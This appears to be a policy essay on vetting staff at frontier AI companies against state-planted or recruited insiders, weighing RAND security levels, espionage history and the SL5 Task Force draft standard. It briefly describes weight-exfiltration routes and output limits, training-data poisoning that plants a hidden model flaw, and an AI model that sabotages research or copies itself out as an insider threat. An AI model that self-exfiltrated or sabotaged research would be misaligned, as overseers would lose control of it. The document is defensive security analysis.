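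The premise gives a strong reason to go beyond a single check at hiring, but a weaker reason to go beyond SL3 as a whole. Some of the arguments for deeper vetting only show that the six-monthly screening should be done properly. According to Huxiu, corporate security officers already recommend checks on finances and social ties, and even polygraphs.

### How much deeper vetting has to find

Deeper vetting plausibly finds some of the remaining spies, but finding some may not be enough. Suppose vetting stops half of all planted candidates and a state sends three. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 87.5 percent. Even if vetting stops 80 percent of them, the chance is still about 49 percent. An OC5 operation, with up to a thousand people and several years, could send more than three.

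These invented numbers leave out the harm a failed attempt does to the state. A hacker whose phishing message fails can send another a minute later. A planted agent takes years to train, and one who gets caught may give information to the FBI. A state might decide not to risk its agents at a company that vets carefully, even if most of them would pass. Vetting could then prevent more attacks than it detects, though nobody would see the ones it prevented.

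Some spies would pass even deeper vetting. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) accept in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk and that foreign agents are hard to catch. Ana Montes, one of RAND's examples of a recruited insider, spied for Cuba from within US intelligence for well over a decade. Deeper vetting can still be worth having, but it would not be enough on its own to protect a company from a state.

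### Controls that reduce the need for trust

The main rival view is that companies should focus on technical controls, so that they rely less on trusting their staff. Delaney and colleagues analyze insider threats in terms of means, motive and opportunity. They list security vetting as evidence about motive, and access controls and monitoring as evidence about opportunity. A company has to guess at an engineer's motives, but it can test whether the engineer is able to copy the weights. If the engineer can't copy them, it matters much less whether a foreign state is paying the engineer.

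From SL3 on, RAND's own proposal prevents even authorized users from reading the weights directly. One option is a set of approved functions, through which a researcher sends data to the model and gets results back. The security team has to design these carefully, because an engineer could call a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight repeatedly until they had copied the whole model. The other options are a server that limits how much data comes out, and an isolated room with no network connection and no personal devices. RAND would let at most 100 people use the limited server, 50 use the isolated room, and 20 copy the weights.

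At SL4 the limit on output moves into hardware, such as a cable that can carry only so much data, and it covers all connections combined. RAND suggests a ceiling of about 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, copying the weights in full takes 20 years, and copying only four bits of each 16-bit weight takes 5. RAND also warns that for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. Copying that quarter at four bits per weight would take 15 months. These times assume that the thief uses the system's entire output without anyone noticing. To be safe, RAND recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller.

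RAND also calls for confidential computing at SL4, in which a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights, runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. For SL5 it proposes a tamper-proof device that would store the weights and never output them to anyone. In 2024 RAND knew of no working version. If someone built a reliable one, there would be much less reason to vet the engineers who use the model.

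Experts seem to expect more from such hardware than from vetting. RAND reports that its interviewees overwhelmingly agreed on only two points, that sound security infrastructure is important and that confidential computing is promising. When Gekker and colleagues had experts rank priorities in AI security, confidential computing came fourth, a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth, and personnel vetting was not in the top ten.

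However, the controls are also disputed. RAND describes a heated debate about output limits, which some experts considered extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would obstruct legitimate work without stopping theft. Anthropic's published controls include bandwidth limits and multi-party access, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that the company does not present them as protection against sophisticated insiders or states.

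### The people who build and run the controls

The best reply to the rival view is that employees build and run the technical controls. They write the code for the approved functions, set the output limit and look after the encryption keys. A state that recruits one of these employees may not need to recruit a researcher.

Under RAND's benchmarks, this group grows as security improves. The security team has at least two dozen people at SL3, or 5 percent of the company's headcount if that is more, and about 100 at SL4. Some SL4 monitoring systems are invisible to most employees, so the few who know about them are especially valuable to an attacker.

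Some people whose jobs have little to do with AI also have powerful access. Experts told RAND that even systems with several layers of defence often have "break glass" access for emergencies or legal compliance. Someone in operations or the legal department may be able to obtain every relevant encryption key. This access worried RAND because it bypasses so many defences at once and some of the departments that hold it know little about technology. A company that vetted only its researchers would overlook these people.

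Two-person approval helps even if the company has vetted nobody. If one employee in a hundred were a foreign agent, and the company paired people at random, only about one pair in ten thousand would consist of two agents. But a state can place more than one agent, and an agent may be able to influence who reviews the work. An attacker might also get both approvals by recruiting one employee and hacking another's laptop. RAND addresses this at SL4 by requiring a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that other people can see the change and block it. The delay works if someone reads the change and understands it.

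Technical controls therefore reduce the number of people the company has to trust, but each of them matters more. This supports deep vetting for the people who can copy the weights or change the controls, but weakens the case for giving the same vetting to every researcher who uses the model through a restricted interface.

The controls also don't protect everything a company might want to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an engineer can pass on some training methods in a brief conversation, and a visitor can pick one up from a glance at a screen. Limiting the data that leaves a server doesn't prevent this. Delaney and colleagues are also concerned about insiders who sabotage research or misuse a powerful internal model, neither of which requires removing the weights. A company depends more on the honesty of its staff to prevent these harms.

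### Where RAND's experts parted ways

RAND's experts disagreed over SL4 and SL5, and their disagreement affects how much vetting a company needs. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker. If they are right, a company needs only background checks, screening every six months and restricted interfaces, and a nuclear-style reliability program would add cost without improving security.

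The opposite view, that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, also counts against deep vetting at SL5, because the spies would get in anyway. The objection is weaker at SL4, because vetting might stop some of the far more numerous ordinary state operations even if it could not stop the top-priority ones.

RAND doesn't say how many experts held either view, or whether those at AI companies tended to favor one. It says the experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which ones provide most of the protection. The reliability program's place on the SL4 list is therefore weak evidence that the experts considered it decisive.

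They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The number affects vetting because an investigation that is manageable for 30 people may not be for a thousand.

A more practical objection is that companies have more urgent problems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3 at the time. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported that security assessments still placed OpenAI and Anthropic below that level in December 2026. RAND generally advises companies to implement one level's measures before investing in the next, since costs rise steeply. On that advice, a company should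 secure any poorly protected copies of its weights before it starts asking engineers about their relatives abroad.

RAND makes an exception for companies that have to move up several security levels within a few years. They should start early on anything that can't be done quickly, which probably includes deep vetting. A company that expects to need SL4 in two years is already hiring some of the people who will have access to the weights by then. If it waits until then to vet them deeply, a planted agent among them will have had two years to earn promotions and the trust of colleagues.

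## What the record of clearances shows about catching spies

Advocates of deeper vetting assume that it catches some of the spies whom ordinary checks miss. The US government has vetted people deeply for decades, so its experience is the best available test. In 1985 US authorities arrested 11 Americans for spying, including John Walker, who had betrayed the Navy for 20 years. A government commission then complained that the rules for granting clearances "beg for a firmer basis in research", as Fischer recounts in *Espionage*. In response, the Defense Department founded a research center, PERSEREC, which has since kept a database of American spies.

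### The known spies and their clearances

PERSEREC's fourth report on the subject, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 US citizens. Courts convicted most, while others fled, died before trial or received immunity. Most of the 209 gave or tried to give defense secrets to a foreign government, but the list also includes people who leaked to the press or broke export laws. Herbig relied on public sources and grouped the spies by when they began.

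| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Held no clearance | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Had money as a motive | 41% | 45% | 28% |

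Over the whole period, 138 of the 209 people, or 66 percent, held a clearance when they began spying. Another 62 had none, and the status of the remaining nine is unknown. Of the 62 without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice with access to classified information.

Spies need access to secrets, and the government normally gives access only to people with clearances, so most known spies would hold clearances even if vetting stopped nearly everyone who meant harm. The database therefore doesn't show that vetting fails two times out of three. To judge how well vetting works, researchers would need to compare the spies who got through with those who didn't, and nobody has counted the second group. Some applicants paid by a foreign government probably read the questionnaire and gave up, and some intelligence services probably decided not to send anyone. The database can't include these people,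 so it makes vetting look less useful than it is.

Uncaught spies distort the record in the other direction. Taylor and Snow (1997) point out that their own list of 139 Americans charged with spying excludes undetected traitors. Heuer, a former US government security researcher, likewise writes in the essay *The Insider Espionage Threat* that the number of undiscovered spies is unknowable. Even the encouraging fall in long spying careers is partly an illusion, because a database that ends in 2015 cannot include someone who began spying in 2008 and is caught in 2030.

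Both lists are also of little use for studying the candidates who worried RAND's experts most. Herbig counts only US citizens. Taylor and Snow leave out foreign agents who came to the United States to penetrate security organizations, unless they became citizens and were caught. If a state trained a foreign graduate and sent them to apply for a research job, neither list would include them.

### Most turned after they took the job

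In a government study called Project Slammer, psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed about 30 convicted spies, most of them in prison. According to Fischer, none had entered a position of trust intending to spy. If that is typical, even a perfect investigation before hiring would have found no intent to spy, though it might have found debts or a drinking problem that later made the person easier to recruit. However, the sample is small and includes only spies who agreed to talk, and a trained foreign agent has more reason to refuse.

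Some spies are planted agents. Cuban intelligence recruited Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn in the late 1970s and told him to find a job with access to secrets. In 1985 he joined the State Department, where he got a Secret clearance and later a Top Secret one with SCI access. The couple worked for Cuba for 30 years. Herbig doesn't list him among the 62 spies without clearances, so the 138 with clearances may include a few people who were already agents when investigators examined them. She also describes John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman who worked for North Korea and tried to place young Koreans in jobs with access to classified information.

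In 2010, US authorities arrested one planted candidate, Glenn Shriver, before he could start work. Chinese intelligence officers had paid Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, about $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and the CIA, and he hid these contacts on his CIA application. The public record doesn't establish whether the screening exposed him or the agencies already had information about him.

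Of the 207 spies whose route into espionage Herbig could establish, 120 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and the rest joined through family or friends. In Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, which covers 148 cases from 1945 to 1998, the authorities caught almost 40 percent of volunteers before they did any damage, but only 7 percent of recruits. Volunteers are easier to catch because they have to find a buyer, and the FBI watches embassies and has undercover agents pose as buyers. Recruits already have a buyer, who can also teach them how to avoid attention.

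These early arrests therefore make stopping state recruitment look easier than it would be for a company. They also resulted mostly from counterintelligence (finding and disrupting foreign spies) rather than vetting. An AI company can't watch embassies, and the FBI might not notice an employee who offered model weights for sale online.

Some motives leave traces that vetting can find, such as debts in a credit report, but a private grievance or sympathy for another country may not. Money was a motive for 28 percent of Herbig's most recent group, and divided loyalties were a motive for 22 percent. In the same group, 68 percent received no payment, so a search for unexplained wealth would have missed them.

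Foreign services recruited 30 of the spies in Fischer's data. They coerced 6 of the 30, and 21 had relatives abroad or of foreign origin. This gives investigators some reason to ask about foreign ties. But across all the cases, Fischer found that the relatives usually played no part in the recruitment and usually came from friendly countries. A company that rejected everyone with family in China, for example, would lose many loyal employees and still miss most of the spies in this record.

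### How Hanssen and Montes lasted so long

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for the Soviet Union and then Russia over 22 years, according to NOIR4USA, a website about insider spies. He held clearances throughout and knew how the FBI searched for spies because that was part of his job. The FBI never gave him a polygraph. In 2000, American investigators bought a file on him from a former Russian intelligence officer. The file included a recording of his voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints. The FBI arrested him in February 2001.

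A regular polygraph or a thorough review of Hanssen's finances might have raised suspicion earlier, but neither was certain to work on someone who knew the methods. An informant in the intelligence service he spied for exposed him, which is a common way for spies to be caught. *Be Aware*, a guide to how US agencies catch spies, warns that even a clever spy has no protection against such informants. A private company has no informants in foreign intelligence services, so it would depend on the government to learn about a spy in the company and pass on the warning.

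Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, where she became the top analyst on Cuba. Marta Velazquez, a fellow student and Cuban agent, had recruited her in 1984. In March 1985 the two flew to Madrid, where Cuban agents gave them false passports for the trip to Prague. They received another set there and flew on to Cuba for training, which included practice polygraphs, as Herbig recounts.

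Cuba had prepared Montes for federal record checks and polygraphs. Her own passport records would have shown a trip to Spain, and she passed a polygraph in 1994.

A colleague reported Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, in 1996 because he suspected that Cuba was influencing her. A security officer interviewed her, but she admitted nothing, and he filed the matter away. Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington and told it about her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, after she had spied for about 17 years. Vetting had failed to catch her both before and after she was hired, but the record of the 1996 interview helped once the FBI's search gave the officer a reason to return to it.

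The case of Harold James Nicholson is more encouraging. Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and failed a routine polygraph in October 1995. The CIA and FBI then put him under surveillance and examined his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. By then he had betrayed CIA trainees he had worked with, but repeated checks ended his spying after about two and a half years. He might have continued for much longer if the CIA had checked him only before hiring him.

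Repeated checks also miss spies. By 2001, at least six Americans had kept their clearances after being screened again while they were spying. Some checks also depend on what the spy chooses to disclose. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor with a TS/SCI clearance, had to report his foreign contacts. In 2011 he began a relationship with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information, but he listed her on his forms under a man's name. An AI company that asked its engineers to report foreign contacts would have the same problem and fewer ways to check their answers.

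### What colleagues notice

RAND cites a Defense Department figure that people had noticed concerning behavior in almost 40 percent of cases. Noticing is only the first step in catching a thief, so this figure is not the chance that colleagues will catch one. Someone also has to report the behavior, and the security team has to investigate it properly. Someone noticed and reported Montes's behavior in 1996, but she went on spying for another five years.

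The figure could be too high or too low as an estimate for all thieves. If colleagues' suspicions help to catch thieves, thieves who behave normally are more likely to escape and never enter the data. Colleagues may also remember ordinary behavior as strange after an arrest. But some may have noticed something and never admitted it to investigators. The figure also doesn't measure how many honest employees behave in ways that concern their colleagues. If many do, most reports will be about innocent people.

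### An engineer at Google

The best-documented theft from an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He took information about the chips and software in the data centers where Google trains its models, but the case did not involve model weights.

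Over the next year he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, as Business Today reports in *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While still at Google, he received an offer to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government. In December 2023, shortly before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

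In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports that he was also fined $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500. Ding has appealed, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

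The case is weak evidence that states recruit AI engineers, since the court did not find that China had recruited Ding. It is better evidence about the timing of checks. On the prosecutors' account, an investigation in 2019 would have come before both the theft and the Chinese job offer. Screening every six months, as RAND recommends from SL3, might have revealed the company he founded, but only if it included a search for outside business interests in China. Monitoring uploads to personal accounts had the best chance of catching him, because it could have detected the theft itself in 2022.

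Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still copied files for a year. A trained agent backed by an intelligence service would presumably be harder to notice.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea provides stronger evidence that a state can place people in private companies. It has had IT workers apply for remote jobs under false or stolen American identities, mainly to earn money for the government. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a security-training company, disclosed that it had hired one. He had passed four video interviews, a reference check and a background check because he was using a real American's identity. KnowBe4 found out when the laptop it had sent him began loading malware.

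These workers often have helpers in the United States who receive the laptops and keep them online, so that the workers appear to be in the country. In July 2025 a US court sentenced one helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. The workers she helped got jobs at more than 300 US companies.

A clearance investigation would probably have exposed KnowBe4's applicant, because it can include fingerprints and in-person interviews. But the company could have done much the same by asking him to collect the laptop at an office and show an identity document. It needed to confirm that the man on the video call was the man whose record it had checked. A longer questionnaire about debts and foreign relatives would not have confirmed this, since he could have given the other man's answers.

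The scheme makes RAND's concern about planted candidates more credible, but it doesn't mean that all planted candidates need such elaborate vetting. A simple identity check can catch someone who uses a stolen identity, though an agent who applies under their own name, with a real degree and no convictions, would pass it.

### One agent among 200 employees

Vetting also has to avoid accusing too many innocent people. Suppose a company has 200 employees with sensitive access, one of whom is a foreign agent. Its vetting has a 50 percent chance of flagging the agent and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other employees. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real rates.

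On average, the vetting flags 0.5 agents and 3.98 innocent employees (2 percent of the other 199), or 4.48 people in total. A flagged person therefore has roughly an 11 percent chance (0.5/4.48) of being the agent.

An employee who passes the vetting still has about a 1 in 390 chance of being the agent, down from 1 in 200 beforehand. Passing roughly halves the company's risk from that employee, but it doesn't justify relaxing the technical controls on the weights.

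The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following table shows. In the last row, the company runs two checks and flags only people who fail both. Each check has the original error rates, and their results are independent.

| Invented scenario | People flagged on average | Chance that a flagged person is an agent | Chance of flagging an agent who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 2% of others wrongly flagged | 4.5 | 11% | 50% |
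| One agent, 10% of others wrongly flagged | 20.4 | 2.5% | 50% |
| Only one company in ten has an agent, 2% wrongly flagged | 4.0 | 1.2% | 50% |
| One agent, must fail two checks | 0.3 | 76% | 25% |

A rate of 2 percent may be optimistic. About 80 percent of the 150 American spies known by 2001 had at least one problem that counts against someone under the clearance rules, such as debts, drug use or foreign ties. But many loyal people have debts or relatives abroad, and researchers could not establish how much more common these problems were among spies. A company that flagged everyone with such a problem could easily flag far more than 10 percent of its staff.

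Flagging only people who fail two checks greatly reduces false accusations, but it lets three out of four spies through. The checks also would not be independent in practice. Gambling debts might cause an honest engineer to fail both a credit check and an interview about money, so the second failure would add little evidence of spying.

These numbers are a stronger argument against dismissing people because of a single flag than against using flags to decide whom to investigate. A company could temporarily suspend four or five people's access to the weights while it investigated each case, much as officials do in the nuclear weapons program. Similarly, after Nicholson failed his polygraph, the agencies that caught him examined his travel and finances before they arrested him.

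## A private clearance system: the draft SL5 standard

An AI company that wants to investigate its staff in depth has to design most of the procedure itself, because RAND's benchmarks only name the kind of program it should have. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, published a more detailed draft standard. Under the draft, each company would run a private version of the clearance system, grading every job by sensitivity and then questioning, interviewing and rechecking the people who hold them.

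### Who wrote the draft

The Task Force started in March 2025 and grew within the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, led it with the AI security researcher Lisa Thiergart. It had around 40 members that May. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a later page, puts the Task Force's technical side alone at 100 people, including government specialists and security engineers from frontier developers.

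The draft's acknowledgments name OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people named don't necessarily endorse all of the draft, but some of those who would have to run the vetting had a chance to object to it. The acknowledgments also name two people from Irregular, the security company of Dan Lahav, who co-authored the RAND report, so the draft isn't a fully independent check on RAND's views.

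The Task Force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to do so within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, special chips and the capacity to vet people. A company that started vetting on the day it chose SL5 would have six months to investigate everyone who already handled its weights.

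The draft is voluntary to adopt, and most of it is an overlay on a catalog of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. Many of NIST's controls have blanks, such as how often to rescreen staff. The Task Force fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance.

Thiergart now heads Security Level 5, an AI security lab that is building prototype data centers with frontier developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training program MATS. The projects listed on the page include air gaps, physical security and supply chains, but not vetting, so the draft's rules for staff may be tested later than its rules for buildings.

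### What the draft protects, and from whom

The draft assumes RAND's strongest attacker, OC5, with about 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion for one operation.

Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect the value of its models to come increasingly from the research the models do inside the company, and less from serving customers. A rival state would then have reason to sabotage the models as well as steal them. The draft therefore covers research, software, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out, as well as the weights. A thief could use those answers to train an imitation.

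This increases the number of employees who could do serious harm. Someone who prepares training data may have no way to copy the weights, but could slip in examples that give the model a hidden flaw. A company that vetted only the people with access to weights would miss that person.

The draft also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a type of insider. It leaves measures specific to that threat for a later version.

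### A tier for every job

Under the draft, a company assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the protected models and to security-critical infrastructure. The company reviews each level once a year and whenever the job's duties change significantly. Outside developers who work on critical components also get a level.

US federal agencies already grade their own jobs in a similar way. Federal regulations require them to use a common system to rate how much damage someone in each position could do to national security.

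Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, described the idea on the forum Hacker News in January 2026, under the username luiscosio. A company labels its assets by sensitivity, including weights, training data and the tools its AI agents use. Each label determines who may have access, where the asset may run and what the company logs. Under this approach, an engineer's level depends on the most sensitive asset they can access, regardless of seniority.

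| Level | Checks and monitoring | Duties first listed at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Private SF-86; periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | As SenL-1 | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Private SF-86; more monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Private SF-86; verified interviews with the candidate and references; more monitoring | Notice of travel; acknowledgment that some actions need two people's approval |
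| SenL-5 | As SenL-4, with intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for weight custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The draft describes only the lowest and highest levels. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for weight custodians, people in closely restricted roles who handle the weights. Thiergart and colleagues refer companies to a separate document, the *Sensitivity Levels Framework* of November 2025, for the boundaries between levels, hard cases, and the criteria for deciding who passes. The standard alone does not settle whether a researcher who trains a model through a restricted interface belongs at SenL-3 or SenL-4, which matters because interviews start at SenL-4.

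Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes a coarser scale with lighter checks at the bottom. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of official watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether those models can help with weapons, would also answer questions about foreign ties. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation.

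### The Private SF-86

The draft demands much more of employees at the lowest level than the government does. Employees at every level submit what Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86", a comprehensive disclosure of their background modeled on the government's SF-86. The company can then use any sources lawfully open to a private firm. Read literally, the draft requires this even for a receptionist with a company email account. The government has people in ordinary jobs fill in shorter forms.

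One argument for asking everyone is that people change jobs. When an employee moves from SenL-2 to SenL-5, the company can compare the new disclosure with the one already on file, so someone who made up a history would have to give the same false account both times to avoid a mismatch.

However, the forms would also give the company a file of its employees' debts, relatives abroad and past troubles, which would be useful to a foreign recruiter. The US Office of Personnel Management disclosed in 2015 that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. A company that collects such forms from all its staff has to protect them nearly as well as the weights. Collecting less information from SenL-1 employees would reduce the damage from a leak and probably weaken security only slightly.

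At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the company adds "verified" interviews with the candidate and references to judge character and reliability. If verification includes meeting people in person, it would also catch applicants with stolen identities, like KnowBe4's North Korean hire. It would do so only at these two levels, though checking identity in person is cheap enough to do for everyone.

### Slower rescreening than RAND's

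Under the draft, a company rescreens people at SenL-1 every 18 months. The interval shortens at each higher level, to 13 months at SenL-5. The company also rescreens anyone who moves to a job with a higher level or whose monitoring raises a concern.

These intervals are surprisingly long compared with RAND's benchmarks, which call for extensive screening every six months for everyone with access to weights or sensitive systems, starting at SL3, two levels below SL5. Over five years, a person on RAND's schedule is screened ten times, compared with four times for a weight custodian under the draft and three for a SenL-1 employee. If an employee gets into trouble on a random day, the next scheduled screening is on average three months away under RAND's schedule, six and a half months away for the custodian, and nine for the SenL-1 employee.

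That doesn't make the draft weaker overall, since RAND never defined its screening. A new disclosure and interviews every 13 months would probably reveal more than a criminal record search twice a year. Monitoring continues between these reviews, and a good program could detect a problem within days.

The draft's intervals are much shorter than the five years between a clearance holder's questionnaires. A company cannot access most of the databases that the government checks between questionnaires, so it has to ask the employee more often to learn the same things.

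The draft cites the *Sensitivity Levels Framework* for its rescreening intervals but doesn't justify them. Custodians are the people a state would most want to recruit, yet the draft requires rescreening them only five months sooner than employees with ordinary access. A company could run a credit report and record search on custodians every six months and conduct the full set of interviews once a year.

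### Nobody alone in the Red Zone

The draft's strictest rules for staff depend on where they work. The company keeps its protected models on a network with no outside connection, and the weights are held in isolated systems within it called Weight Enclaves. All the network's equipment, and every desk from which someone can use it, must be in Red Zones, which are rooms that follow the US standard for handling TS/SCI information, with interlocking doors, alarms and no wireless devices.

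In adapting that standard, Thiergart and colleagues replace the government clearance with SenL-5. This extends TS/SCI equivalence to people, which RAND's benchmarks left unclear. The company's own chief security officer or site manager approves the rooms, which a government official would normally do. Thiergart and colleagues list this as another open question because it isn't clear how much assurance a company's approval of its own rooms provides.

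Only someone with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 employees and equipment vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. Two authorized people must be in the zone at all times.

This rule is hard to reconcile with a small top tier. Many researchers would use the protected network without handling the weights, but their desks would be in Red Zones. Suppose 60 of them, all at SenL-4, share an office. If one escort could watch ten people (an invented figure, since the draft sets no ratio), the office would need six SenL-5 employees who did little else. The company could instead raise all 60 researchers to SenL-5, but the level would no longer be reserved for custodians.

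The SL5 Task Force may be moving toward a narrower rule. Its revised *Personnel Screening* control, from June 2026, focuses on people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, which far fewer employees need. But the *Security Architecture Overview* in the same edition keeps the SenL-5 requirement for Red Zones. Limiting SenL-5 to the enclaves would make the system easier to staff, but it would let less thoroughly vetted people work unescorted near research secrets and training data, which the draft is also supposed to protect.

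Two people must approve operations on the weights, such as copying them, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person's half works alone. Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule partly by the limits of private vetting against sophisticated attackers.

Other controls in the draft also assume that some dishonest people will pass vetting. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, because all code there must first be tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop theft of the weights even if every other control fails.

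### A custodian from job offer to departure

Ines, a hypothetical engineer from Portugal, gets an offer to manage weight storage at a company in San Francisco. The company has already rated the job SenL-5.

Ines fills in the Private SF-86. The company confirms her degree and past jobs, but her American credit report covers only the three years since she moved, and American court records contain nothing about her twenties in Lisbon. An investigator interviews her and then her references, two of whom are in Portugal. The company then decides whether to approve her. It has a commercial reason to approve her, since it chose her for the job and needs to fill it.

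If the team can't wait for the result, the company may give Ines provisional access with extra safeguards. For example, it could bar her from approving operations on the weights and have a SenL-5 colleague escort her in the Red Zone.

Once Ines passes, she signs the agreements for her level. Assuming each level adds its duties to those of the level below, she promises to keep the company's secrets, accepts monitoring, gives notice of her travel and limits any outside work. She also has to report foreign contacts, and her whole family is foreign. If the rule covered every call to her mother, the security team would soon stop reading the reports, so the company needs to specify which contacts count, such as officials or strangers who ask about her work.

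On an ordinary day, Ines enters through a pair of interlocking doors designed to stop anyone from following her in. Another authorized person is always inside. When she needs to copy the weights to new servers, a second person must approve the copy. NIST advises companies to consider rotating these duties so that the same two people don't always approve each other's requests.

The company rescreens Ines after 13 months, and she signs her agreements again at least once a year. In her second year, her brother takes a job at a firm owned by a foreign state. If she reports this, the company can rescreen her early. Security, legal, and personnel staff handle the case together, and they can suspend her access if they see signs of risk. If she doesn't report it, the company might learn of the job from her brother's online profile or from a reference at the next interview, or it might never find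 out.

After four years Ines resigns, and the restrictions on former custodians begin, though the draft does not list them. The company can hold her to her promise of confidentiality, but California courts generally refuse to enforce a promise not to work for a competitor. The company can cancel her access on the day she leaves. After that it no longer monitors her or asks about her contacts, although she still knows how the enclave works and who guards it. A foreign intelligence service might find her easier to approach than when she worked there.

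### What a company cannot do

Ines's vetting would be unusually thorough for a private employer, but Thiergart and colleagues do not think it matches a clearance. They describe private vetting as "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be enough for SL5.

Companies don't have the government's records of travel and suspicious payments, and they can't search the files of counterintelligence agencies. A suspected spy's name could appear on Ines's form without a company noticing anything unusual.

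Companies also lack some of the government's power to get honest answers. Knowingly lying on the real SF-86 is a federal crime. An applicant who lies on the private version can lose the job, but that does little to deter a trained agent who wanted the job only for the access. References and former employers can decline to talk to either a company's investigator or a federal one, but they are probably more willing to help the federal one.

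The government also has more legal protection than a company does. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), US courts have generally refused to review whether an agency was right to deny someone a clearance. A company that rejects an engineer because of relatives in China gets no such deference and could face a claim of national-origin discrimination. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to ignore the foreign ties that the Private SF-86 was meant to reveal.

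These gaps may matter less against a well-prepared agent, whom a company could miss even with access to federal records. Ana Montes, for example, obtained and kept a U.S. government clearance while working for Cuba. The gap is probably larger after hiring, when a company would learn of an informant's tip only if the government passed it on.

The SL5 Task Force became more explicit about this in its revised screening control of June 2026, where it calls vetting at the highest levels "an active area of research" and sets out two paths. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and judges candidates, which the Task Force thinks would provide the strongest assurance. The other is the SenL system, which companies can run alone but would benefit greatly from information shared by the government.

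The revised control no longer mentions the Private SF-86 or describes private vetting as inherently limited, although the *Open Questions* page still includes that warning in different words. The version number is still 0.1, so two companies could both say they follow that version while using different screening rules.

### Employees from other countries

The US government generally reserves clearances for citizens. Thiergart argued in the talk *Security* (2025) that frontier developers can't follow that rule without losing many of their best researchers. In her view, they have no time to build an all-citizen workforce, and US clearance procedures are too slow for the industry. She would rather treat as an asset anyone who wants to work for the American side and can pass some new form of vetting.

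Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, that in July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who could not get a clearance is smaller, because the figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, but even 35 percent would be too many to exclude.

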